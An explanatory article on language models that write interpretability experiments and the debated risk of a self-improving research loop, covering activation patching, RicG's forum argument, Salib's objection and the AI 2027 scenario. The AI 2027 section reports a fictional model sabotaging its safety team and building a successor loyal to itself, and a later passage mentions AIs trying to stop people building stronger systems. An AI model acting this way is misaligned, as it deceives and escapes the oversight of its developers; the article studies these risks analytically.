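# Language models that write interpretability experiments, and the risk of a self-improving research loop

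## What does it mean for a language model to write interpretability experiments?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their abilities from huge amounts of text instead of having them programmed by hand. A company that sells access to a model may not know how it arrives at any particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out, largely by experiment. They feed a network carefully chosen sentences, record or alter the numbers inside it, and see how the output changes. People used to do nearly all of this work, but language models now do a growing share, from proposing an explanation to writing and running the code that tests it.

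Some writers worry that a language model could use what it learns about how neural networks work to improve them, including itself. The improved model could then do the same research better. If each round makes the next one more productive, AI could improve faster than people can check or control it.

Interpretability researchers openly want something close to the first half of that worry. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, lists better network design and more precise control of a network's behaviour among the field's possible practical goals. Whether a real loop follows is much harder to answer, and depends on what an interpretability experiment consists of, which parts of it a language model does, and which network the model studies.

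### Inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019, is a popular test case because it is tiny by current standards. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, OpenAI trained it to predict the next word of a text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257.

Training produces a set of weights, the stored numbers that determine what the network computes. GPT-2 small has 124,439,808 of them. *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, breaks this total down into 38.6 million that turn tokens into lists of numbers, 28.3 million in the attention heads, 56.7 million in the feed-forward layers, and a small remainder that mostly encodes word position. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new temporary numbers, called activations, for each input. An experimenter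 who changes an activation therefore affects only that run, whereas editing a weight affects every later run.

The network has 12 layers. MosaicML, a machine-learning company, gives a width of 768 and 3,072 neurons per layer for a GPT-2 of this size. The width means that the network represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. Every layer adds to the numbers in that list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

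Attention heads and neurons both add to the stream. Attention heads, 12 in each layer and 144 in all, move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes how strongly to attend to each token so far, then copies some information from the tokens with the highest values. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number from the 768 numbers at that position, which determines how much of a fixed pattern it adds to the stream.

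Single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, although early researchers often treated each neuron as standing for one thing. Attention heads have the same problem. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations, usually across many neurons, that correspond to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as the text being in French. The common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) already teaches it as a standard method.

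A circuit is a set of components that together perform one identifiable task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe a network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them. The circuit is the part of the graph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers can therefore test a supposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the network can still do the task.

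### One experiment, step by step

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An English speaker would continue with "Mary", and GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher score than "John". Researchers call the task indirect object identification. The scores are logits: the network computes one for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The experiment needs only two of them, and their gap is the logit difference:

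LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive LD means that the network favours "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average LD of 3.56, and the network favoured the correct name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

That shows that GPT-2 small can do the task, but not where in the network it happens. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, can locate the parts involved. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

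1. The clean run. Give the network the original sentence and save the output of every attention head. LD is 3.5.
2. The corrupted run. Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the sentence reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and LD falls to −3.0.
3. The patched run. Give the network the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from there. LD is 0.9.

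To compare heads, researchers turn the result into a normalised effect:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) = (0.9 + 3.0) / (3.5 + 3.0) = 0.6

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. An effect of 0.6 means that patching the output of a single head moved the network more than halfway back to "Mary", even though the correct answer for the input is still "John".

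The two sentences differ only in which name appears twice, so the head must carry information that depends on this difference. It may also do other things that this experiment can't reveal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts, and describes several alternative prompts for the same task. Putting new names into the same grammatical slots shows where the network represents the names themselves. Using three unrelated names, so that none appears twice, helps to find and confirm all the components involved.

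The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the originals. The two tests can give different results when, for example, a component C works only if A and B both give it the right signal. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, so A looks irrelevant, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, which makes A look essential. Heimersheim and Nanda use this example to argue that neither test can replace the other.

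A researcher repeats the patched run for all 144 heads and looks for those whose effects stand out. Zhang and Nanda did this sweep over 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the answer to the output. A sweep helps researchers find heads to investigate, but most of the explanation comes from follow-up experiments.

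### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes do the main work, in order:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has come up before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for the subject of the sentence) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads give to "John".
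- Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two further classes, previous-token heads and induction heads, provide another way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps because hedging lowered the network's training loss when it was wrong. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, called backup name movers, took over their function. Such backups can make an important head look less important than it is in patching results.

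To test the explanation, the researchers knocked out everything outside the circuit, and the remaining heads still achieved 87% of the full network's logit difference. The circuit also helped them find a weakness. If GPT-2 small picks "Mary" because that name doesn't repeat, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

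The account is still incomplete. The team searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network differently, and found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect of 3.56. They also did not explain the feed-forward layers, which hold almost half of the weights. They studied one simple task in a very small network, chosen partly because it looked tractable. The task is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to it because a one-token answer is easy to score and an earlier circuit is available for comparison.

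### Which steps a language model can take over

Nothing in the experiment above needs a laboratory bench. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the case that this is a "dream problem" for research agents: most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an intervention on the network can check many of the claims. (An agent is a language model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a code interpreter.)

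Programs that don't use a language model have for some time been able to run patching sweeps and identify the attention heads that matter for a task. Deciding what each head does has been harder to automate. Sharkey and colleagues described this stage in 2025 as less formulaic, because researchers rely on intuition to form a hypothesis, design a custom experiment and start again when it fails.

Language models can now attempt that stage. The agent that Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built takes one component of a known circuit at a time and goes through these steps:

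1. It writes Python code to inspect the component's activations, runs the code and summarises what came out.
2. It proposes a hypothesis, in a sentence or so, about what the component does.
3. It plans a test, for example a patching experiment, and specifies beforehand which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it.
4. It writes and runs the code for the test. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the model, which may revise the code, with up to five attempts.
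5. It reads the result and gives a verdict. After a refutation it proposes a new hypothesis, with the failed one still in view.

People still supplied the network, the examples of the task and the list of components. The agent did everything from there to the finished explanation. The stronger models usually produced hypotheses that fitted their observations, and more of the problems came later, from incomplete test plans and faulty code.

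Other groups give the agent less specific instructions. *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes months of using agents for the company's own research. The tool Goodfire found most important lets an agent work in a Jupyter notebook, a document that shows each piece of code followed by its results, so the agent can run one step and look at the output before writing the next.

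### Labelling is not the same as experimenting

Much automated interpretability work uses a fixed pipeline, in which people decide in advance which data to collect and the language model only labels the results, rather than writing experiments. OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons worked this way, as does Delphi, a program from the research group EleutherAI that writes descriptions of features.

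A fixed pipeline can't run further experiments when an explanation is doubtful. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that a manual check of Delphi's explanations for 50 features of Google's Gemma 2 model found 38% to be faulty. Some described the text that activates a feature, when the feature's actual role was to make certain words more likely in the output. An agent can catch this mistake by strengthening the feature and checking which words the model produces.

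Some designs fall in between. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives a language model ready-made programs, one that finds features and another that explains them. The model chooses how to combine them and uses the results to test hypotheses.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared a pipeline with an agent. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the heads of known circuits, including the one for Mary and John. In the pipeline, Claude received a single batch of results, with comparison sentences drawn at random, and had to explain each component in one go. As an agent, Claude worked in rounds, each time reviewing the latest results, listing three to five hypotheses, and requesting the next experiments with its reasons. It also wrote its own sentences, such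 as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", which tested whether one head responded only to verbs of giving. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

Here, a model writes experiments when it chooses the question in this way. Doing so doesn't automatically lead to better answers. The agent's explanations matched those of human experts about as well as the pipeline's did, and the agent built for Gemma 2 equalled Delphi's scores without beating them. But these scores measure only the final explanation, so we can learn little from them about how well the agents experiment.

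### Who studies whom

Every such experiment involves two roles. The investigator model designs, writes or runs the experiment, and the subject model is the network under study. In the work of Haklay and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 was the investigator and GPT-2 small was one of the subjects. The roles can combine in four ways:

- A strong model studies a weak one.
- A model studies its peer, meaning a different network of roughly equal ability.
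- A model studies a copy of itself. The copy has the same weights but runs separately, and the investigator receives its activations as printed numbers, just as it would GPT-2's.
- A model studies and changes itself. It uses what it finds to alter its own weights, and the altered model carries out the next round.

The published agents described above all belong to the first arrangement. Their subjects were GPT-2, other networks of up to about eight billion weights, and dozens of miniature networks that researchers had built to contain a known circuit. This is partly because patching requires the subject's weights, or at least the ability to overwrite its activations. Anyone can download GPT-2, but only the developers of Claude and GPT-5.4 have that access to their models, so only they can set up an experiment in which one of those models studies a copy of itself.

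The four arrangements differ in how a finding can affect the investigator. A finding about one head in GPT-2 small helps the investigator only if something similar holds in much larger networks. A finding about a copy of the investigator applies to it directly, since the weights are identical, but the investigator doesn't change until a person or a program acts on the finding. The experiment itself produces a new version of the investigator only when a model changes itself. The patching code can stay much the same in all four cases, apart from the name of the network it loads and the number of heads it tests.

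## Why might AI-run interpretability lead to self-improvement?

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model able to study and change itself could set off a runaway process. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The author, who posts as RicG, had written a first version about twelve days earlier but withdrew it when another user worried that it might give someone the idea. Then OpenAI published its work on explaining GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4, and RicG decided there was nothing left to hide. RicG still thought automating interpretability was good at the time, and expected the danger to come later, with much stronger models.

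RicG thought interpretability might let a very capable model improve itself quickly, without the great deal of computing power needed to train a better one. RicG was replying to people who thought a sudden takeoff impossible because such training is the only way to get a better model, and accepted that this was true of the AI of 2023.

### From network to code

The argument runs roughly like this:

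1. A company trains a model that outperforms people in most fields. Its safety training works well enough for the company to keep using it.
2. The model becomes able to do good interpretability research, and the company lets it study its own weights.
3. After perhaps a couple of years of research, the model has worked out the algorithms that its network learned in training, and has written them down.
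4. The model replaces parts of its network with ordinary code that does the same job.
5. The model improves that code directly, without a new training run, and uses its improved abilities to find the next change.

Writers on AI call this recursive self-improvement: each improved system produces the next.

Most of the argument rests on the difference between editing code and training a network. Training adjusts huge numbers of weights by small amounts until the output gets better, and nobody chooses the method that the network ends up with. A programmer can replace one function with a faster one and check the result. RicG thought that a model that could edit itself this way would need only its weights and "pen and paper", not the supercomputer that trained it. Shortages of chips or training data would then barely slow it. This route therefore differs from two better-known ones that RicG mentions,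 in which AI designs faster chips or better network architectures.

### What the argument assumes

RicG lists eight assumptions. In plainer words:

- It is possible to turn neural networks into algorithms.
- Algorithms are easier to reason about than weights.
- Self-improvement in code can sustain itself, with each improvement bringing about more than one further improvement of the same size.
- Intelligence can go far beyond what deep learning, the training of large neural networks, can reach.
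- Algorithms extracted from a network run efficiently enough on available hardware.
- A model's abilities carry over to new situations better than its safety training does.
- Solving interpretability might not show anyone how to align an AI, meaning how to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.
- Powerful AI will be widespread before anyone has solved interpretability or alignment.

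Only the first five points bear on whether a model could improve itself this way. The other three are RicG's reasons for expecting the result to kill everyone, and a reader could reject all of them and still think the process would work.

RicG calls the assumption about hardware "maybe my shakiest hypothesis". A neural network's computation is mostly matrix multiplication. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, do this extremely fast because they carry out thousands of identical operations at once. Ordinary code often branches and looks things up, which these chips do poorly. A program extracted from a network could therefore need far fewer operations and still take longer to run.

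RicG doesn't assume that the whole network is interpretable, since the model could leave some parts as they are and edit the algorithms around them. The argument is harder to dismiss because partial success might be enough, but it matters a great deal which parts can be converted.

### A network that learned to add

Seth Herd, the main critic in the comments, said he had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades. He objected that there is no known way to get from what a network does to an algorithm. RicG answered by citing a network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

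The network does addition modulo 113, which means sums start again from zero at 113, like the hours on a clock. So 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right, so it must have learned a method.

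The network uses trigonometry, in effect placing each number *n* at mark 14 × *n* on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, going round as many times as necessary. 100 lands on mark 44, since 1,400 is twelve full turns plus 44 marks, and 50 lands on mark 22. Adding the two angles gives mark 66, which is where 37 lands.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it can't simply add the angles. It combines them with the identities taught in school:

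cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is 2π × 14/113, the angle the dial turns for each step of 1. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One dial isn't enough. The number 29 sits at mark 67, right beside the correct answer, and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials, with multipliers of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the dial for 35, the numbers 29 and 37 lie almost opposite each other, so 29 scores −0.99 there. With equal weight on each dial, 37 gets a total of 5 and 29 gets about 1.4. (The real network weights them somewhat unequally.)

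Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Removing any of the five frequencies severely harmed the network's performance, while removing all the others did no harm. When they kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that the formula requires, the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, fell by 77%. This is a small example of an interpretability finding improving a network, although the network already made almost no mistakes and the change had no practical value.

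RicG's point was that anyone who understood the network could throw it away. One line of Python does the same job:

`(a + b) % 113`

The line of code computes each sum exactly with one addition and one remainder operation, while the layer of neurons alone uses about 131,000 multiplications.

The example shows that extraction is possible, but it makes the argument look stronger than it is. The researchers had chosen the task, so they knew the one-line program before they began. A program that faithfully copied the network's computation would be full of sines and cosines, and someone would still have to recognise that it amounts to addition. That recognition might be the hardest part for a network whose task nobody can state in advance. Nanda and colleagues also stress that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and covered a small network with a single circuit.

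The explanation of how networks multiply modulo a prime came more than three years after the one for addition, even though the program, `(a * b) % p`, was obvious all along. Networks learn multiplication readily, but earlier analyses broke their activations down into regular waves, as had worked for addition, and found every frequency in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that these analyses had used the wrong kind of wave. The network turns multiplication into addition by treating numbers as powers of a single base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A transform suited to multiplication makes the pattern about as simple as it was for addition.

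*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that turns small networks into Python code without help from a language model. For each task, the program trains the simplest network that can learn it, simplifies the weights, and looks for clusters in the activations. In a network that added binary numbers, it found four clusters and decoded them as two bits, the output digit and the carry. It then searches for the shortest formula that links these values. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from examples of inputs and outputs. So RicG's assumption that networks can be turned into algorithms is true of some networks. But the method failed on the other 30 tasks, even though the benchmark contained only simple operations on lists of numbers, which the networks had learned perfectly.

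Large language models also use a version of the trigonometric method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence from three of them, which represent a number as a point on a helix, a circle stretched along a line so that larger numbers don't return to the same place. In one model, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two numbers into one for their sum, and later layers read the answer from it. This supports RicG's view that real models do arithmetic wastefully. But it doesn't offer much room for improvement, because a model with a code interpreter can already do sums in Python without anyone understanding the helix.

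### How much of thinking is like addition?

Herd soon granted that RicG was right about some mental functions, most clearly arithmetic, but he thought arithmetic was an extreme case. His own example was planning, which he believed people do by searching through possible sequences of actions. The search procedure can be written as a short program, but its power depends on a good sense of which options are worth exploring, which comes from large networks with long experience. Herd saw no way to compress this knowledge into code that would run much more efficiently. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and arithmetic are easy for computers, while things people do without effort, such as seeing and walking, are hard for them.

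RicG replied that the search could still move into code, since the search procedure a giant network learns is probably poor. Training can only find methods that it can reach by small steps, each of them useful. Evolution never produced steel bones, although steel would be stronger, because an animal gains nothing from a tiny change toward steel. A designer can skip the intermediate steps. RicG asked Herd how he could be sure that intelligence had no equivalent of steel, and whether he could name a non-trivial algorithm that works better inside a network than in code.

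Herd's other main objection was that a network can keep improving as it receives new data, whereas a program extracted from it does not change. This doesn't matter for addition, where there is nothing more to learn, but a system that solves new problems needs to keep learning. Converting such a system to code might make it faster but remove its most important ability. RicG answered that the post was about replacing what a network had already learned, and that how networks learn was a separate matter. People designed the current training method, so a better one might also exist.

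Neither of them had evidence that could settle this. Herd said that he hadn't yet justified his claims and would make the full argument later. RicG conceded that nothing hand-written came close even to GPT-2, and took this as a sign that people had barely explored the possibilities. But the gap fits Herd's view better, because programmers had tried for decades to write down the rules of language, and a small network trained on raw text did better than all of them. In another thread, collected in *All of RicG's Comments + Replies*, RicG guessed that turning a network into algorithms could bring dangerous gains in speed and cost "probably even starting from GPT-3", but the arithmetic examples don't support a claim that large.

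Herd considered the conversion a minor worry even if it worked, because it added only one more route to self-improvement. In Herd's view, a misaligned AI that improved itself by any route would be deadly, and one that already surpassed people might not need to improve at all. Herd thought an aligned AI would probably remain aligned after rewriting itself. Another commenter similarly asked why turning into code should make a self-improving AI any more dangerous. RicG admitted that the title was a little "clickbaity" and said the narrower aim was to answer people who ruled out rapid self-improvement because training runs are expensive. The post does answer them if its assumptions about conversion and hardware hold.

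### Can a model analyse itself?

In the forum thread *New OpenAI Paper*, a commenter on OpenAI's neuron work raised the same fear without mentioning code. The commenter predicted that a GPT-6, then more than three years away, would probably be able to explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. The score measures how well an explanation predicts when a neuron is active. The commenter thought this "seems to be recursive self-improvement territory" and hoped that people would mostly understand GPT-2 through GPT-5 by then.

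A reply doubted that the task was possible for any model, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The reasoning also has a gap, because a list of neuron explanations doesn't show which weights to change or what to change them to. OpenAI had just released such explanations, though imperfect, for every neuron in GPT-2.

Others in the thread argued about whether a model can understand a network as large as itself. One said the investigator must be larger than its subject. If so, a model could never fully analyse itself, and each new model would have to wait for a bigger one to analyse it. Another commenter thought the investigator only has to pass a fixed threshold of ability, because a bigger network has more parts but each part may be no harder to explain. Suppose every neuron combines two neurons from the layer below. A neuron in layer 32 then looks very complicated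 on its own, but it is simple to anyone who already understands layer 31. The opposing intuition was that a more capable network uses more sophisticated methods, which take more intelligence to understand even when someone lays out the pieces.

RicG replied to a similar doubt under the 2023 post, also saying that researchers can proceed piece by piece because networks seem to contain separable circuits. That is partly right, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit show how working piece by piece can go wrong. Describing each head by itself wouldn't reveal that one can take over for another, so a model that edited itself based on such descriptions could get unexpected results.

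### Would a model decline to improve itself?

So far the argument takes for granted that a model able to improve itself would do so. Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes this. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that an AI about to build a more capable successor faces the problem that people face when they build AI: the successor may have different goals and the power to pursue them. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a stronger one to collect steel for it. The stronger AI starts to dismantle the paperclip maker's hardware, because the hardware contains steel. (Salib writes of AIs having fears and reasons, but says that his argument only requires them to behave as if they did.)

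Giving the successor the same written objective might not help. If the objective rewards each AI for the paperclips it makes itself, the two become competitors. A trained network may also pursue goals that differ from its written objective, because other goals earned just as much reward during training. Those goals exist only in its weights. Salib argues that the AI would have to solve interpretability before it could pass them on reliably.

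Salib then asks what order three abilities are likely to appear in: recognising the risk, improving oneself, and aligning the improved system. Recognising the risk looks easiest, since most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. Alignment looks hardest, since nobody has managed it. An AI that acquired the abilities in that order would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would then put off improving itself until it had solved alignment. He therefore expects progress to level off at around human ability.

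RicG's post contains an answer to this kind of objection. A model that edits its own code doesn't have to train a new AI and hope that its goals come out right. Readers made a similar point to Salib, who later replied that a model that alters itself can also end up with different goals, and that the altered version would not want to change back. He made an exception for an AI that had solved interpretability and could monitor its goals closely, which is the kind of AI RicG's scenario begins with.

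But RicG can't rely on this exception entirely. RicG assumes in the post that solving interpretability might not show anyone how to align even the AI being studied, and doubted in the comments that a network contains its goals explicitly. If the model can't find its goals, it can't check that an edit hasn't changed them. The reply works best for narrow changes, such as replacing a circuit for addition with code that gives the same answers. Testing the outputs might be enough for those changes, but they are also the least likely to make a model much more capable.

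RicG also thought that a well-meaning model might study itself because nobody had taught it that this was dangerous. This was one reason RicG published the warning, along with a call to forbid models from examining their own weights.

A simpler reason not to rely on a model's reluctance is that a company can run the whole loop itself, by asking one model to analyse another and using the results to build the next. Salib sets this case aside because he doesn't count improvement directed by people as self-improvement in the usual sense, though he suggests that AIs might also try to stop people from building stronger ones. If a company already uses AI in its research, a model's reluctance matters only if the model refuses the work or sabotages it.

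### The three links

Later versions of the argument rely less on conversion to code. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, suggests that AIs may learn to understand and edit their own weights, design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand, or use some other method. This more general argument can hold even if RicG's shakiest assumption is false, but it is harder to test because it doesn't specify a mechanism.

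What all the versions that run through interpretability have in common is a loop with three links, and each of them can be tested separately:

1. **AI does good interpretability.** A model has to find explanations that are true, including for networks that nobody has explained before. Agreement with a circuit that people have already published is weaker evidence.
2. **Interpretability yields better models.** Someone, whether a person or a model, has to turn an explanation into a more capable network. The method could be new code, a weight edit or a change to training, but it has to achieve more than the same effort spent on ordinary training would.
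3. **Better models do still better interpretability.** The improvement has to reach the abilities that the research uses, and by enough to keep the loop going. A model that does its sums in code instead of on a helix adds faster, but it is no better at designing a patching experiment.

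## Which stories and historical cases are compared to this, and do the comparisons hold?

Nobody has yet seen a model take its own network apart and build a much better one from the pieces, so writers predict how that would go by comparing it to things such as evolution, a nuclear reactor, or a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules. Some of these comparisons can be checked much more thoroughly than others.

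### An AI that untangles itself

The fullest account of such a loop is *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote as a month-by-month narrative. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it builds ever stronger models. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Agent-4 has goals of its own, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. In one of the two endings, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

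In November, Agent-4 comes to understand its own network. It "untangles its own circuits into something sensible and rational", much as a programmer might reduce messy code to a few lines of Python. The result, Agent-5, is partly a neural network and partly a conventional program, with many of its weights rewritten as readable but very long code. Agent-5 is smarter and faster than Agent-4, and OpenBrain soon puts it to work.

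RicG had imagined nearly the same thing in 2023. The story adds a route by which Agent-4 might get there:

1. It runs huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks and builds theories of how they learn.
2. It uses those theories to find efficient, understandable algorithms for jobs such as recognising images, or predicting text as well as GPT-2 does.
3. It works out which of its techniques still succeed on larger networks, and improves them.
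4. It applies them to itself.

The writers give two reasons to expect large gains. The first, which RicG also gave Herd, is that training moves in small steps and can get stuck with a mediocre method. The second is that language models often learn a separate trick for each kind of problem where one general method would do. Like RicG, they use arithmetic as their example. A model can already call a calculator, but it has to wait for the answer. Building a calculator into the network would remove the wait, which looks like a modest saving. The large gains in the story depend on a further guess, that more complicated kinds of thinking also have a general form that Agent-4 could find and install.

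In *AI 2027*, ordinary research drives the acceleration, and interpretability comes later. Agent-3 makes algorithmic progress ten times faster by June, and Agent-4 makes it about fifty times faster by September. Agent-3 has already left most of OpenBrain's human staff with nothing useful to add, but it still finds this detailed kind of interpretability too hard. Agent-4 turns to it partly because people will struggle to follow the work, and partly because it needs more thought than computing. OpenBrain has almost unlimited research labour but is short of computing power for experiments. So the passage describes what a loop might do once it is very advanced, and gives no reason to think that early successes on small networks would start one.

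The second step on the list is a way to test the story's mechanism without waiting for Agent-4. A readable program that predicted text as well as GPT-2 would be strong evidence for that mechanism, and anyone could score both on the same passages.

A story like this makes a mechanism easier to imagine and criticise because it commits to details. *AI 2027* says it aims for that concreteness, and compares guessing the strategy of such a system to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But a story isn't evidence of how likely its mechanism is. Suppose each of the four steps has a 70% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked. All four then succeed only 24% of the time, although the story reads just as smoothly. *AI 2027* also forecasts how fast AI research might speed up. It estimates how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then adjusts for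 help from AI. This method doesn't depend on interpretability, so the dates could be right even if the passage about Agent-4's circuits is wrong.

### Bones, eyes and genes

The argument that training gets stuck relies on a comparison with evolution, for which *AI 2027* gives two examples. One is the human eye, whose light-sensitive cells sit behind their nerves. The nerves leave through a hole in the retina, which gives each eye a blind spot. Octopus eyes have the nerves at the back, so they have no blind spot. Apparently no series of small, useful changes leads from our arrangement to theirs. The other example is the human brain, whose size is limited by what will fit through the birth canal.

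In the comments under *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, RicG makes a bolder version of the same point by comparing bone with steel. Bone stands for the methods a network learns, and steel for the code a designer could write instead. RicG took the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who had argued that designed molecular machines would probably be much better than the ones in living cells. If the comparison holds, much better programs exist for many mental abilities.

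The comparison is limited because people already had steel when they made it, whereas nobody can point to an equivalent for understanding a sentence. Steel is also a worse substitute for bone than it first appears, because living bone grows with a child, thickens under load and mends after a fracture. Herd similarly objects that extracted code can't keep learning.

Researchers can test the steel comparison one ability at a time by writing a program for the same task as the network and comparing their speed and accuracy. Code easily beats networks at addition modulo 113, but networks are far better at predicting ordinary text.

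A different biological comparison appeared in November 2026, after Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could repair and even write the weights of much smaller networks. A Hindustan Times report likened ordinary training to natural selection, because developers set the conditions and let suitable weights emerge, and described Astra's edits as "closer to genetic engineering".

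The comparison captures a real difference, since an editor picks particular weights and has a reason for changing them, whereas nobody picks them in training. But mutations are random with respect to what an animal needs, while the training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error. Direct editing therefore has less of an advantage over training than genetic engineering has over waiting for a mutation.

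Genetic engineering works well on traits that depend on one or a few genes, but badly on traits such as height, to which thousands of genetic variants each contribute a little. If networks are similar, a model could fix a localised fault with a small edit, but could not change something as broad as reasoning that way. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a mild example of the problem, since changing one component can change what others do.

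The comparison gives no reason to expect a loop, though. Genetic engineers have made crops that resist insects, but the crops don't do genetic engineering, whereas a loop would require the edited network to become better at editing networks. The same report mentions observers who speculated about a "runaway train" of self-improvement, an image that assumes the process is already moving too fast to stop. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who took no part in the work, thought Astra could probably do these things only because its training had included similar experiments that people had done. If he is right, Astra is like an engineer following a published protocol, and its success is weaker evidence of what it could do with a network that nobody has studied.

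### Programs that rewrite themselves

The idea of a machine that changes its own program is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) described the planned Automatic Computing Engine to the London Mathematical Society and asked his audience to imagine a machine whose programs, or "instruction tables", could modify themselves if good reason arose. After some time the instructions might be unrecognisable but still produce the same kind of results, much more efficiently. He compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master but added much more by his own work, and thought people would have to call it intelligent.

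*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) opens with two sentences from this lecture. Fan, He and colleagues report that a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights and became more accurate on new maths problems. In the first quoted sentence, Turing wants a machine that can learn from experience. In the second, he observes that letting the machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism for this. The quotation ends there with an ellipsis, omitting Turing's next words, "but this of course does not get us very far."

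The missing words matter because altering an instruction was a routine technique for Turing. Earlier in the lecture he explained how the machine could calculate 1/*a* by repeating the same steps until the error was small enough. To leave this loop, the machine would calculate a number that was 0 while the error was too large and 1 once it was small enough, then add that number to one of its own instructions. Adding 1 would change the instruction so that it sent the machine on to the next task. A machine that does this is rewriting its own program, but a programmer has already decided what the change will be and when to make it.

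Turing's remark therefore separates being able to make a change from knowing which change to make. In the comparison, a model's weights correspond to the instruction tables, and any program that can open a file of weights can already overwrite them. The work of Fan and colleagues went further because the model had graded answers to learn from and could test its edits on practice problems. Turing also had no reason to consider that, unlike each instruction in his tables, a single weight usually has no meaning that anyone could state.

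Turing also argued against expecting much from a machine working alone. He pointed out that a mathematician has had a long training, and even so "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge". Part of this objection doesn't apply to language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they edit anything. A company can also run thousands of copies at once, so a small contribution from each could add up to a lot.

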